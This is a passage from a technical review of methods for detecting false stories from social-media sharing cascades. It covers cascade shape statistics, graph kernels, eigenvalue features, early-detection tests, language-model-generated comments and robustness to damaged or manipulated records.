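The differences between true and false stories look large at the extremes. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. No true cascade went deeper than ten steps, but some false ones went to 19.

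But extremes don't help much in judging an ordinary cascade. Vosoughi and colleagues also had three students rate a second set of cascades, whose claims no fact-checker had covered, and reported Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics for them. This statistic is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the proportions of two groups that fall below the cut-off. It was 0.139 for both depth and maximum breadth, 0.131 for size and 0.066 for structural virality.

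These figures give the maximum accuracy of a very simple detector that labels every cascade deeper than some cut-off false. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on true and on false cascades, can be at most 0.5 + 0.139/2, or about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the detector uses structural virality instead of depth, the maximum is 53%.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

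Even these small differences are not independent of each other, since a bigger cascade is usually deeper and broader too. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) therefore compared cascades of equal size from the same data. According to Albert Orozco Camacho's presentation of the paper, they paired each true cascade with a randomly chosen false one of the same size and dropped those without a match. After matching, the differences in depth, breadth, structural virality and speed almost entirely disappeared. The remaining difference is that false stories are more likely to become large.

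Juul and Ugander also matched Twitter cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions by size, and those kinds of content still spread in different shapes.

In a talk, *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explains how size could account for everything else. He uses a standard model of epidemics in which each person who has the story keeps passing it on until they lose interest. The infectiousness R0 is the rate of passing on divided by the rate of losing interest. When anyone can reach anyone, the next event is a new share with probability R0/(1 + R0) and a loss of interest with probability 1/(1 + R0). A cascade of four people needs three shares and four losses of interest, whatever its shape, so R0 enters the probability of every such cascade through the same factor:

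R0³ / (1 + R0)⁷

Changing R0 makes four-person cascades more or less common but doesn't change the relative odds of a four-person star and a four-person chain. If true and false stories differed only in how readily people passed them on, even a perfect detector would learn nothing more from a cascade's tree than from the number of people in it. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander concluded that warning users about stories that have come through long chains would slow true and false news equally.

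The matched comparison is weaker for large cascades. Only 4% of the cascades in this collection have 25 or more users, and the matched sample follows the sizes of the true cascades. Two users can form only one tree shape and five users only nine, so most pairs could differ little in shape. The largest false cascades probably had no true cascade to match them. The comparison could therefore have missed a difference in shape that appears only in large cascades.

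*Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* (2020), by contrast, reports that misleading articles spread more broadly and deeply than mainstream news while reaching a smaller audience, so a larger audience can't explain the difference. But the study labelled articles by outlet and did not check them individually. Its classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the readers of certain websites, who were more closely connected to each other than readers of mainstream news.

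### Counting the patterns inside a tree

Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes (2020), in *A Kernel of Truth*, suspected that measures such as depth were too coarse to capture any evidence in the tree. They took Vosoughi and colleagues' cascades, which they had received without text, and removed the timing and anything that could identify a user. They then used the Weisfeiler-Lehman graph kernel to compare the trees. This kernel measures how alike two graphs are by counting the small patterns they share.

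The method gives every user a tag and then updates the tags in rounds. A user's new tag consists of the old one followed by the sorted tags of all the user's neighbours. Take a star and a chain of five users each. All ten users start with the tag "a". After one round, the centre of the star has the tag "a-aaaa" and its four outer users have "a-a". In the chain, the two people at the ends also have "a-a", while the three in the middle have "a-aa". The kernel counts all the tags, including the original ones:

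| | a | a-a | a-aa | a-aaaa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Chain | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The method compares the two trees by multiplying the counts in each column and adding the products: 25 + 8 + 0 + 0 = 33. The same calculation gives 42 for the star compared with itself and 38 for the chain compared with itself. The similarity is therefore 33/√(42 · 38), or 0.83, on a scale where identical trees score 1. Before the first round it was 1, because each tree had five users tagged "a". A second round produces no new tag that occurs in both trees, because the star's outer users are next to a centre with four neighbours and the chain's ends are next to a user with two.

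Rosenfeld and colleagues began with more informative tags. A user's tag was either the number of people who had retweeted directly from that user or, in another version, the number of accounts the user followed on Twitter. They grouped both numbers into broad logarithmic ranges so that a tag could not identify anyone. They then fed the tag counts to either a linear classifier (logistic regression) or a nonlinear one (a large set of decision trees).

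The evaluation kept all cascades of the same rumour together, in either the training data or the test data. With a random split, a classifier could have learned to recognise cascades of one widely repeated claim without learning anything about truth in general. The main tests used only cascades of at least 600 users, and the team repeated each test 100 times.

These studies report F1 scores. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds, and is 1 when both shares are 100%.

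| What the classifier used | F1, linear | F1, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Kernel with numbers of direct retweets | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Kernel with numbers of accounts followed | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Size, depth, breadth and the other standard measures did about as badly as having no information, both individually and when the same two classifiers combined 32 of them. The kernel therefore captured some information in the trees that those measures missed, but only a little when it used the cascade alone.

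Adding the number of accounts each user followed raised the score to 0.77. Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran the nonlinear classifier with zero rounds of relabelling, which leaves only a count of the users in each range of accounts followed. The classifier scored 0.68 without any information about links, and two rounds of relabelling, which bring in the links, added 0.09. The counts could be informative because people who spread false news followed fewer accounts on average, as Vosoughi and colleagues had found. The phrase "diffusion pattern alone" in the subtitle of Rosenfeld's paper therefore overstates how much the shape of the tree contributes.

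Naumzik and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media*, got more modest results from 13,650 cascades in the same collection. In their model, each share temporarily raises the rate of further shares, by an amount that depends on the user, the story and the position in the tree. They fitted one version to true rumours and another to false ones, then labelled each new cascade according to the version that made it more probable. Balanced accuracy was only 65%, even though the model used the timing of shares, the users' follower counts and account ages, the emotions in the source post and whether the topic was political.

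That result is close to the lower scores in the table. A classifier that labels everything positive has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the proportion of positives, so a no-information score of 0.16 implies about 9% positives. At that proportion, the error rates of Naumzik and Feuerriegel's model would give an F1 of about 0.25. The comparison is rough because the two studies used cascades of very different sizes, but it suggests that the score of 0.77 is the exception.

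Both teams also tested cascades at an early stage. After 24 hours, when 57% of the users had appeared, Rosenfeld and colleagues' best classifier achieved 89% of the score it reached on complete cascades. After one hour, with 17% of the users, it still beat the standard measures computed on complete cascades. When Naumzik and Feuerriegel refitted their model to the first five retweets, it ranked cascades about as well as it did with the whole record. An original post and five retweets can form only a few shapes, so their model must have relied mostly on the users, the timing and the story itself.

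### Whether attackers would find the shape hard to change

Rosenfeld and colleagues call patterns of diffusion "naturally robust". They argue that a hoaxer can reword a post or return under a new name, but can change the shape of a cascade only by influencing what many honest users do. They did not test their classifier against attacks, and they note that the available data limit how far anyone could demonstrate this robustness.

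The argument would be stronger if the trees recorded what honest users did, but Vosoughi and colleagues inferred the links from follower lists and timing. A hoaxer can therefore change a link without influencing anyone. Suppose Eve follows both Cal and an account that the hoaxer controls. Cal shares the bridge story, Eve reads it and decides to share it, and the hoaxer's account shares it a second before she does. Under the usual rule, the hoaxer's account is now treated as her source, so the tree changes shape even though Eve did what she would have done anyway. DeVerna and colleagues point out in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) that the potential for error in rebuilding a tree grows with its size, which matters here because the 0.77 comes from cascades of 600 users or more.

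The most useful tag in the kernel is also among the easiest to fake, because anyone can follow or unfollow accounts without help from other users. But a hoaxer can do this only with accounts they control, so shifting the tally for a cascade of 600 honest users would still take many such accounts. Only simulated campaigns can show how many.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also argue that manipulators further from the source would have less influence on their classifier, because most of its performance came from users within two steps of the source. But manipulators can get close to the source by retweeting it early, and the coordinated accounts in Cinelli and colleagues' election data were closer to it than other users were.

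Relying on cascade size protects a detector better in some ways. To make a false story pass as true, a hoaxer would have to shrink its cascade, but they can't delete other people's shares, and buying more would only make the story look more like false news. However, they could get round this cheaply by having many accounts post the claim afresh, so that it spreads in many small cascades. Bought shares could also make a true story look false to the same detector.

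Vosoughi and colleagues removed suspected bots before their main analysis. When they put the bots back, false news still spread further and faster than true news. This suggests that the bots active on Twitter at the time did not account for the difference. But their operators had no reason to make them imitate the spread of true news, so these cascades cannot show whether the shape of spread would still predict truth if bots did.

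### Describing a tree by its eigenvalues

*Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026), the most recent attempt to extract more information from a tree's shape, describes each tree by its eigenvalues, which are numbers computed from the table of links. A number λ is an eigenvalue if we can give every user a value, not all zero, so that the values of each user's neighbours add up to λ times the user's own. For example, 2 is an eigenvalue of the five-person star, because we can give the centre the value 2 and everyone else the value 1. The values of the centre's neighbours then add up to 4, which is 2 × 2, and each outer user's only neighbour has the value 2, which is 2 × 1.

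Cai and Zafarani collected 35 formulas, most of them bounds, that connect eigenvalues to properties of the tree, and sorted them into five groups: branching, size, cohesion, distance and how fast something moving at random would spread through the tree. Under one bound, no user can have more neighbours than the square of the largest eigenvalue. This limit is 4 for the star, which is the actual maximum, and 3 for the five-person chain, where nobody has more than two neighbours.

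Some of the formulas use the Laplacian, a related table that has each user's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link. If μ_i are its eigenvalues other than zero and n is the number of users, then for a tree

structural virality = 2/(n − 1) · Σ 1/μ_i

This gives 1.6 for the star and 2.0 for the chain, the same as counting the steps between users by hand. Eigenvalues can also distinguish trees that have the same values on standard measures. Cai and Zafarani show two nine-user trees with the same depth, breadth and structural virality, but whose smallest nonzero Laplacian eigenvalues are 0.166 and 0.198. The less balanced tree has the lower value.

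The extra detail did not improve detection. Cai and Zafarani tested several methods that had only the structure to work with, on 2,761 cascades from Weibo and 766 from Twitter16:

| Accuracy | Weibo, two labels | Twitter16, four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 47.9% | 23.0% |
| Graph convolutional network | 48.9% | 27.4% |
| Standard measures of shape | 59.7% | 33.0% |
| Eigenvalue formulas | 59.4% | 33.6% |

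Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. False rumours make up 54.8% of the Weibo cascades, so a classifier that always answered "false" would score less than five percentage points below the one that uses eigenvalues. On Twitter16, always choosing the most common label would give 26.8% accuracy.

Bi-GCN, which uses the words of the posts as well as the tree, scores well above 80% on Twitter15, a collection with the same four labels. Nearly all of that accuracy must come from the words, or from the words and the tree together. A detector that stays accurate after someone damages its links may therefore have relied mostly on the text, as did UPFD, which lost little accuracy when Dou and colleagues removed every link.

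The spectral study also gives reason to doubt that false news has a single typical shape. Among small Weibo cascades, false rumours usually had a larger top eigenvalue than ordinary posts, which suggests bigger hubs, but among large cascades they usually had a smaller one. False rumours also tended to form longer, less compact trees, and these differences varied less with cascade size. They seem to conflict with Juul and Ugander's result, but the Weibo data compare false rumours with ordinary posts, which may differ in topic as well as truth.

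To see what their classifier had learned, Cai and Zafarani rearranged the users in its trees. At each step, they considered every way of moving one leaf (a user from whom nobody else reshared) to a new parent, and made the move that most increased the predicted probability of "fake". One tree went from a depth of 2 to a depth of 5 and grew a single heavy branch. In one step the tree became deeper but the probability fell, so depth alone did not explain the prediction. In another experiment, they made a tree steadily broader, and the probability both rose and fell.

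A researcher who names the wrong source for someone whose share went no further also moves a leaf. In Naumzik and Feuerriegel's data, the average cascade had 60 tweets, and 57 of them were leaves. Two reasonable ways of rebuilding a large cascade can disagree about the source of most of its sharers, so the resulting trees can differ by hundreds of these moves. Cai and Zafarani's classifier changed its estimate after a handful of moves on small trees. They did not run it on the same cascade rebuilt in different ways, so their results don't show how often the choice of method alone reverses a verdict.

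## Tests on cascades cut off early

A detector that judges a post while it is still spreading has an incomplete record, because most of the replies and shares have not happened yet. Researchers simulate this with an early-detection test. They take finished cascades, delete every reaction after a chosen deadline and run the detector on what remains. They repeat this for several deadlines to plot accuracy against time. At a deadline of zero, the detector has only the source post.

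Some teams set the deadline in hours, others as a number of comments or a percentage of the cascade. The choice matters because reactions come in quick bursts. *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025) tested deadlines from 0 to 24 hours. On two of its three datasets, the detector was almost as accurate with the first hour of replies as with the full record. On the third, which combined several sources, it needed more comments. Xia and Jia found that several detectors became slightly less accurate on Twitter16 after 12 hours, probably because the later comments were noisier.

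A deadline set as a percentage of a cascade's final size is the least realistic kind, because nobody can identify the first 10% without knowing how large the cascade will become.

### How accuracy grows with the record

In *Ahead of the Spread*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) set cut-offs as percentages and tested a range of detectors on 489 PolitiFact stories and 5,683 GossipCop stories. They treated Bi-GCN and UPFD as unusable until at least one person had reacted, so the time-zero scores come from detectors that use only the story itself. These include BERT, an older language model that they adapted to the task, and BREAK, which uses images as well as text.

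| Accuracy | PolitiFact, 0% | 10% | 30% | GossipCop, 0% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN | – | 66.1% | 77.7% | – | 82.4% | 84.1% |
| UPFD | – | 86.0% | 88.6% | – | 82.4% | 86.7% |
| BERT | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| BREAK | 87.2% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 87.8% |

With a tenth of the PolitiFact record, Bi-GCN was only seven points better than a classifier that labels every story "real", and twelve points worse than BERT, which used no reactions. UPFD did much better, perhaps because a few sharers are enough to show what kind of audience a story has. But it still needed 30% of the record to overtake BREAK on PolitiFact, and its lead there was about one story in a test set of 98. On GossipCop at 30%, it was still behind in accuracy, though slightly ahead on F1. Early in a story's spread, then, a good detector based on the story itself may work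 better than one that relies on the record of its spread.

Some of the loss at early deadlines may come from how researchers train the detectors. In *Collaboration and Controversy Among Experts*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained six detectors on up to 16 comments per post and again on only two, then tested both versions on posts with two comments. On Twitter15, all six did better after training on two, by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. On two Weibo collections, training on up to 16 usually worked slightly better. The differences are small, but they suggest that a detector trained on complete Twitter cascades can do worse on young cascades than one trained on young cascades.

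### Learning when to stop reading

A fixed deadline treats every post alike, although some posts attract clear rebuttals within minutes and others never do. *CED* (Song, Tu and colleagues, 2018), short for Credible Early Detection, lets the detector set a separate deadline for each post. The detector processes a post's reposts in order, ten at a time, using a recurrent neural network that carries a running summary from one batch to the next.

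After each batch, CED estimates the probability that the post is a rumour. It stops and labels the post a rumour if the probability reaches a threshold α, or not a rumour if the probability falls below 1 − α. Otherwise it processes the next batch. With α at 0.875, a post whose probability goes from 0.60 to 0.80 to 0.90 is labelled a rumour after the third batch.

Training rewards the network for giving the correct label a high probability from the stopping point onwards, for keeping later probabilities on the correct side of the threshold so that further reposts would not have reversed the classification, and for stopping early. The reward for stopping early is −log β, where β is the proportion of the sequence the network has read, so it is 0.69 for stopping halfway and 2.30 for stopping after a tenth.

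The best version of Song and colleagues' detector also uses the source post. On 8,050 Weibo posts, with α at 0.875, it reached 94.1% accuracy using an average of 13.2% of the reposts. Raising α to 0.975 increased accuracy to 94.7% and the proportion of reposts used to 17.9%. A classifier given only the source post was about 88% accurate, so the early reposts added roughly six percentage points.

On 988 Twitter items, raising the threshold made the system read more and lowered its accuracy from 72.1% to 70.4%. With the higher threshold, it caught every rumour but also flagged more than half of the non-rumours. A network can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and a stopping rule based on that probability then stops at the wrong moment.

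CED's results also depend on how many reposts remain after an early cutoff. These Weibo posts had 624 reposts on average, so a tenth is 62, about twice as many posts as in an entire Twitter15 cascade in Cui and Jia's version. Song and colleagues say CED cuts detection time by more than 85%, but they measured this in reposts, not hours.

### What cutting an archived cascade leaves out

An archived cascade cut off at one hour can differ from the record as it stood then, because posts may disappear before researchers collect it. Suppose Bob replies to the bridge post within an hour but deletes his reply the next day, and researchers collect the cascade a month later. Their one-hour version will lack his reply, although a live detector would have read it. Song and colleagues could not retrieve some of the posts on their lists because users had deleted them or platforms had closed the accounts.

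*DELL* (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that platforms may also remove malicious comments written to support misinformation. Such removals probably make early-detection scores overstate how well detectors perform, though the loss of honest rebuttals has the opposite effect.

An archive can also give a detector information that was not available at the time. UPFD describes each sharer using their past tweets, some of which may date from after the story spread. Deleting the late sharers does not remove those tweets from the early sharers' features. Late replies can also state whether the story is true. Song and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people typically share fact-checks 10 to 20 hours after the misinformation. Data collected up to a 24-hour deadline can therefore include replies that debunk the story, which is unlikely with a one-hour deadline.

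These tests also rely on rumours that had already attracted attention. Song and colleagues took their additional Weibo rumours from the platform's centre for handling misinformation, and their other posts from threads nobody had reported there. The rumours averaged 668 reposts. Fact-checking sites supplied the labels for Twitter15 and Twitter16, so those false stories had also attracted enough attention for someone to check them. Most new posts never attract attention, and a live detector has to judge them before anyone knows which will.

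The selection affects time-zero scores most. A classifier that read only the source post reached 80.9% on the standard Weibo collection. Given the difference in topics Cui and Jia found in this collection, part of that score may come from separating news from entertainment, which would not help the classifier tell a false news report from a true one.

### Making an early snapshot resemble the complete cascade

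Zhuang, Chen and Li (2024), in *Towards Robust Rumor Detection with Graph Contrastive and Curriculum Learning*, use complete cascades to teach a detector how early cascades tend to develop. Their system, RERD, first builds a representation of the source post from its spread, treating retweets with and without added text as separate evidence. Like Bi-GCN, it passes information up and down the tree. It also uses the sharers' profiles.

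RERD then compares an early view of each training cascade with a complete one. For the bridge post, the early view might contain the source and the replies by Ann and Bob, while the complete view contains all five posts. Contrastive learning makes the representations of the two views more similar and those of different cascades less similar. After training, the network needs only the early view, and its output is meant to match what it would have produced from the whole cascade.

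This can work only to the extent that the beginning of a cascade predicts its end. If two bridge rumours have identical first hours and only one later attracts a link to a traffic camera, the network must represent their first hours in the same way, however many complete cascades it has trained on.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested five other problems: noisy spread, incomplete spread, scarce labels, wrong labels and users who have disappeared. For the two label problems, they used curriculum pseudo-labelling, in which a network's own predictions serve as extra training labels, usually starting with the most confident ones. RERD outperformed its competitors on three benchmarks in ordinary, early and damaged conditions. Testing one system on all these problems is valuable because real records combine them. The test with missing users is particularly relevant to early detection, since cutting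 off late posts does not reproduce the loss of those users.

### Modelling belief as an epidemic

A young cascade may offer too few replies to learn from, and a large one too many irrelevant replies. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemiology-informed Network for Robust Rumor Detection*, try to handle both by adding a simple theory of how people react to a claim. Everyone starts out in an Unknown state and moves to either Support or Denial. If U, S and D are the numbers in each state, they change as follows:

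U_(t+1) = U_t − αU_t − βU_t

S_(t+1) = S_t + αU_t

D_(t+1) = D_t + βU_t

α and β are the rates at which undecided users move to Support and Denial at each step. A step is one level of depth in the tree, not a period of time. With α at 0.3, β at 0.2 and 100 undecided users, one step leaves 50 undecided, 30 supporting and 20 denying. A second step leaves 25 undecided, 45 supporting and 30 denying. The network replaces these counts of users with lists of numbers and adds further learned weights, then combines the result with the output of an ordinary detector such as Bi-GCN.

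To train this part, Jiang and colleagues had the language model Gemma 2 label each reply as positive or negative towards the post it answered. They used these labels to work out each reply's attitude to the source post, so that disagreeing with someone who denies the claim counts as support. They then trained the network to match the resulting proportions of Unknown, Support and Denial at each depth. The network doesn't need Gemma 2 after training.

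Two labels fit real conversations poorly. Ann's question about where the bridge collapsed neither supports nor denies the claim. If Gemma labels both her question and Dee's helpful answer to it as positive, Dee counts as a supporter of the claim, even though her answer disproved it.

Once training has fixed the weights and the two rates, the output of the epidemic part depends only on a tree's number of posts and its depth. Two trees that match on both get the same epidemic features, even if everyone in one believes the claim and everyone in the other mocks it, because only the ordinary detector uses the text of the replies. The epidemic part therefore gives that detector a learned summary of the tree's size and depth, both of which shrink when a researcher cuts the cascade off early.

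The addition still raised Bi-GCN's accuracy, from 84.6% to 86.9% on DRWeibo, a newer Weibo collection, from 93.7% to 94.6% on the standard Weibo collection, and from 82.0% to 82.7% on PHEME. Jiang and colleagues then grouped the test trees by depth (1, 2 to 5, and above 5) and found that their network outperformed two other models in every group. Some of these groups were small, with only about 94 Weibo test trees at depth 1 and about 56 DRWeibo test trees in the deepest group.

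Depth is a poor substitute for time. A post with a depth of 1 can be minutes old and have hundreds of direct replies, or it can be old and have attracted little interest. A network that does well on finished shallow trees may not do as well on the first hour of trees that later grow deep.

### Generating the missing reactions

Other researchers replace the missing reactions with generated ones. Earlier systems learned the structure of past cascades and generated likely paths for a new story. Gu and colleagues object that such systems mostly reproduce the statistics of past cascades and perform poorly on stories unlike those in their training data, because how people spread a story depends on what it is about. Language models can take the story's content into account. Chen, Wei and colleagues, in *Structure-aware Propagation Generation with Large Language Models for Fake News Detection*, use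 one to generate spread that also follows the structure of real discussions.

In *Let Silence Speak*, Nan and colleagues (2024) generate only comments. Their system, GenFEND, prompts a language model to respond as users with many different profiles and combines the comments from each group of users. DELL generates a whole conversation. It picks each invented user's age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, political leaning and voter registration at random. The language model comments on the story as that user, or chooses an existing chain of comments and replies to it. A GNN takes the resulting network as input, along with the language model's notes on matters such as emotion, propaganda techniques and who disagrees with whom.

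In CAMERED, Wang, Li and colleagues train the comment generator itself. They add ten small modules to a language model and combine them in different ways so that the comments vary. They train the modules on real comments and on short texts about the people and places in each post. They also train a second network to distinguish the generated style from the human one, and train the modules to produce comments that this network misclassifies. In the main test, each post had two real comments, and the generator supplied 14 more to match the 16 in training. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.4% on Twitter15 and from 83.7% to 86.2% on Weibo.

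Gu and colleagues simulate the spread with software agents in a system called AVOID. It works in several steps:

1. A text classifier judges the story. If it is confident enough, the process stops there.
2. For the harder stories, AVOID places agents in a network copied from real users. Their personalities come from clusters of real comments in the training data.
3. Ordinary agents read, like, comment on or forward the story. A few "verifier" agents, modelled on influential users who cite sources, can also use fact-checking tools and post warnings.
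4. A GNN reads the simulated cascade, and the system combines its output with that of a network that reads the story.

AVOID uses no real reactions, so its scores were the same whether 0%, 10% or 30% of the record was available. It scored 90.8% on PolitiFact, 2.8 points (about three stories) higher than the best competing text-based detector, and 89.3% on GossipCop, where its lead was 1.5 points.

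The simulated cascades also resembled real ones on average. For PolitiFact, the simulated cascades had an average depth of 4.5, compared with 4.2 for the real ones, and 58% of their comments were positive, compared with 55%. But a detector would need the simulated reaction to a particular story to resemble the real reaction to that story, and similar averages do not show that it does.

### Whether generated reactions add evidence

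Dee disproved the bridge rumour because she had found a traffic camera. A language model that has read only the bridge post can invent a sceptical reply, and even an invented camera, but it has no way of knowing whether the bridge is standing. Once the post and the model are fixed, its comments vary only by chance. In the notation of information theory,

I(truth; generated comments | post, model) = 0

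so the comments carry no information about the truth beyond what the post and the model already contain.

Comments generated by a large language model can still make a detector more accurate. The model may have learned relevant facts that a small detector has not, or it may flag a suspicious phrase and explain what is wrong with it. The comments give the detector the language model's analysis of the post, but they cannot replace accounts from witnesses.

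The experiments mostly fit this interpretation. Nan and colleagues found that generated comments could be more effective than real ones, and Wang, Li and colleagues found the same in most of their settings. Invented comments should do worse if comments help by reporting what people at the scene noticed. Wang, Li and colleagues also found that CAMERED worked best when posts had about as many comments in total in testing as in training. As the numbers diverged, accuracy fell, sometimes below that of detectors with no generated comments. An unfamiliar input format could explain this drop, since extra evidence should not reduce accuracy.

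The style of the comments also matters. Wang, Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite real comments in a more formal or playful tone while keeping their meaning. Adding more of these rewritten comments made detection worse. Comments from a generator with about 220 million parameters improved CAMERED's scores by 1.8 points on average, as much as the comments that DELL's and GenFEND's methods produced with a far larger model. If knowledge of the world were the main benefit, the larger model should have had a clear advantage.

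An example from Wang, Li and colleagues shows that the truth of a comment may matter little. For a post about a child cheering a basket by LeBron James, CAMERED generated a comment calling James a rookie. They present this as knowledge the post did not contain, but James's rookie season had ended in 2004, more than ten years before the post.

Wan and colleagues tested DELL by gradually removing the generated comments from the test stories. On a dataset that includes machine-written misinformation, the score hardly changed even when only 10% of the comments were left. They conclude that DELL benefits from even very few comments, but we would expect the same result if most of the comments added nothing. On PHEME, removing the components that analyse comments lowered F1 by at most 0.02, while removing those that analyse the story lowered it by 0.03 to 0.05.

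AVOID's verifier agents are an exception to the information argument, because their fact-checking tools can add outside facts. Removing these agents clearly reduced accuracy. But the labels for PolitiFact stories come from PolitiFact's published verdicts. If the tools can retrieve those verdicts, or if DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the agents, was trained on them, the test measures how well the system retrieves or recalls existing verdicts. To measure how much the agents help with new rumours, researchers would have to use stories newer than the model and restrict the tools to documents that existed when each story appeared.

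## Random-damage tests and training on altered copies of a cascade

A random-damage test deletes posts or links, or corrupts their features, anywhere in the cascade, and then measures accuracy again. This resembles the damage a rate limit or a faulty collector does to a record more closely than an early-detection test, which always deletes the latest reactions.

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026), a benchmark for graph models in general, trains a model on undamaged graphs and freezes its weights. It then either deletes a fixed fraction of the links at random or adds random noise to every node's features. The noise has five strengths, from a tenth of each feature's normal spread to twice that spread.

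Because the weights are frozen, the model's accuracy shows how well a working detector would perform if its records suddenly got worse. A model that trains on damaged data can learn to work around the damage, so its accuracy instead shows how much evidence the damaged data still hold.

The bridge cascade has four links, and in the two-layer network described earlier, Dee's objection reached the source post with a strength of 0.12. If a test deletes the link between Dee and Ann, or between Ann and the source, the strength falls to 0. If it deletes Bob's or Cal's link, the strength rises to 0.14, because the source has one fewer neighbour. The average over the four deletions is 0.07, a moderate drop that no single deletion causes.

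Random deletion usually does little damage to large cascades. Suppose three replies among several hundred expose a rumour. If a test deletes each post with probability one half, at least one of the three survives seven times out of eight. Even if it deletes 90% of posts, at least one survives 27% of the time. A hoaxer who could choose what to delete would need to delete only those three.

### What random damage does to detectors

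In *Towards Robust False Information Detection on Social Networks with Contrastive Learning*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2022) reported that slight changes to a conversation graph could make the predictions of existing detectors "collapse". According to the survey *Fake News Detection Through Graph-based Neural Networks* (2023), the team found that even a minor punctuation change could reverse a prediction. They responded with RDCL, a training method that adds noise to the text representations and alters the cascade's structure, for example by dropping links.

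A detector that changes its prediction about whether a bridge has collapsed because of a comma is relying on something irrelevant. But a detector can be quite unstable on individual posts while its average accuracy barely changes, because some reversals correct mistakes. Suppose a detector is right about 850 of 1,000 posts, and a perturbation reverses 60 of its predictions. If 35 of those were right and 25 were wrong, accuracy falls by only one percentage point, from 85% to 84%.

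Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller random-damage test in *Propagation Structure-Semantic Transfer Learning for Robust Fake News Detection*, masking increasing proportions of the node features, the links or both in PolitiFact and GossipCop. Their system, PSS-TL, trains one "teacher" network on the text of the stories and another on which stories share users. A third network learns from both. They kept the teachers separate so that garbled text would not distort what the system learns from links, and vice versa.

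PSS-TL was the most accurate system under all three kinds of damage. Masking features greatly reduced Bi-GCN's accuracy on PolitiFact but hardly changed PSS-TL's on GossipCop. Masking links sometimes made UPSR, a competing system, more accurate. UPSR, EBGCN and DECOR all reweight or rebuild doubtful links, and on PolitiFact they lost more accuracy when half the features and half the links were masked together than when either was masked alone.

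Chen and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of noise made each other worse. That may be right, but masking both also removes more information. If masking features lowers the score by four points and masking links lowers it by three, a combined loss of seven would not require an interaction. An interaction would also be hard to detect on PolitiFact, because their test set has about 62 stories and each one changes the score by 1.6 points. Masking also only removes information, without adding false links or misleading replies.

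There is a more basic problem with testing damaged links on these two collections. Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, compared five GNNs with a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network that averages the features of all the nodes and ignores the links. On GossipCop the perceptron scored 90.8%, within a point of four of the GNNs, and the fifth GNN scored 96.1%. On PolitiFact the perceptron scored 74.3% and the best GNN 82.7%, but the margins of error overlapped. (Their text gives the perceptron higher scores than their table, 93.9% and 80.9%, which would make the gaps smaller still.)

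When they then rewired the links at random, accuracy stayed above 90% on GossipCop and well above 70% for most models on PolitiFact. When they instead shuffled the features among all the nodes in the dataset, two GNNs did no better than guessing on GossipCop. Two others still scored around 80%, perhaps because they could infer a graph's label from its size or density.

Karn and Jensen trained their models on the rewired graphs, so their results don't show how an already trained detector would cope with rewiring. They do show that the links in these collections add little information beyond the features. More than three quarters of the nodes are one step from the story, so there is little structure to lose. As with UPFD, a detector that stays accurate on these collections without links may hardly have used them.

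Karn and Jensen also made artificial graphs to check that GNNs can use links when links matter. In one class the nodes were densely linked to one another, and in the other they formed a star. GNNs clearly beat the perceptron when the features were noisy and the structure was informative. A damage test on graphs like these could measure the effect of damaged links, though real cascades don't divide so neatly into these two shapes.

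Random deletion also misses the effect of losing particular users. *Graph-based Modeling of Online Communities for Fake News Detection* (2020) removed the most active users from a GossipCop graph in steps, starting with those who had shared more than 10% of the articles in a class, then 5%, then 1%. Performance fell at each step. After the last step, the graph still had 65% of its original density, but most versions of the detector no longer beat text-only systems. These users connect many stories, so suspending a few hundred of them could harm such a detector more than random gaps of the same size.

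Results for the same model also differ between datasets. *CasHyper* (2026) predicts how cascades will develop, not whether posts are true. When its developers deleted links at random, it was most stable on their Twitter data, but its performance on another dataset fell noticeably once more than 20% of the links were missing. They present the results as evidence of resilience to randomly missing links, but warn that this does not guarantee robustness to other kinds of noise.

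### Contrastive learning and its loss

RDCL and most of its relatives use contrastive learning to make a detector ignore damage. RERD used it to match early and complete views of a cascade, while these methods match altered copies. A common form of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s_j/τ) ) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the two copies, and each s_j is the similarity between one of those copies and a different cascade. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

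Suppose one copy of the bridge cascade lacks Bob's reply, which said only that the collapse was terrible. Its similarity to the other copy is 0.9, and its similarities to two other cascades are 0.1 and 0.2. With τ at 0.5, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1.49, so the loss is −log(6.05/8.76), or about 0.37. If the alteration instead removes Dee's reply with the traffic camera, and the similarity to the other copy drops to 0.3, the first exponential becomes 1.82 and the loss rises to about 0.91.

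Training will reduce that loss again. The network can find other evidence in the cascade that leads to the same representation, or it can learn to give Dee's reply less weight. Only the first makes it a better detector. If the network gives both copies exactly the same representation, that representation can't contain anything that only one of them holds, including the fact that someone posted a picture of the bridge standing. The method therefore works well only if the alterations leave the important evidence in place.

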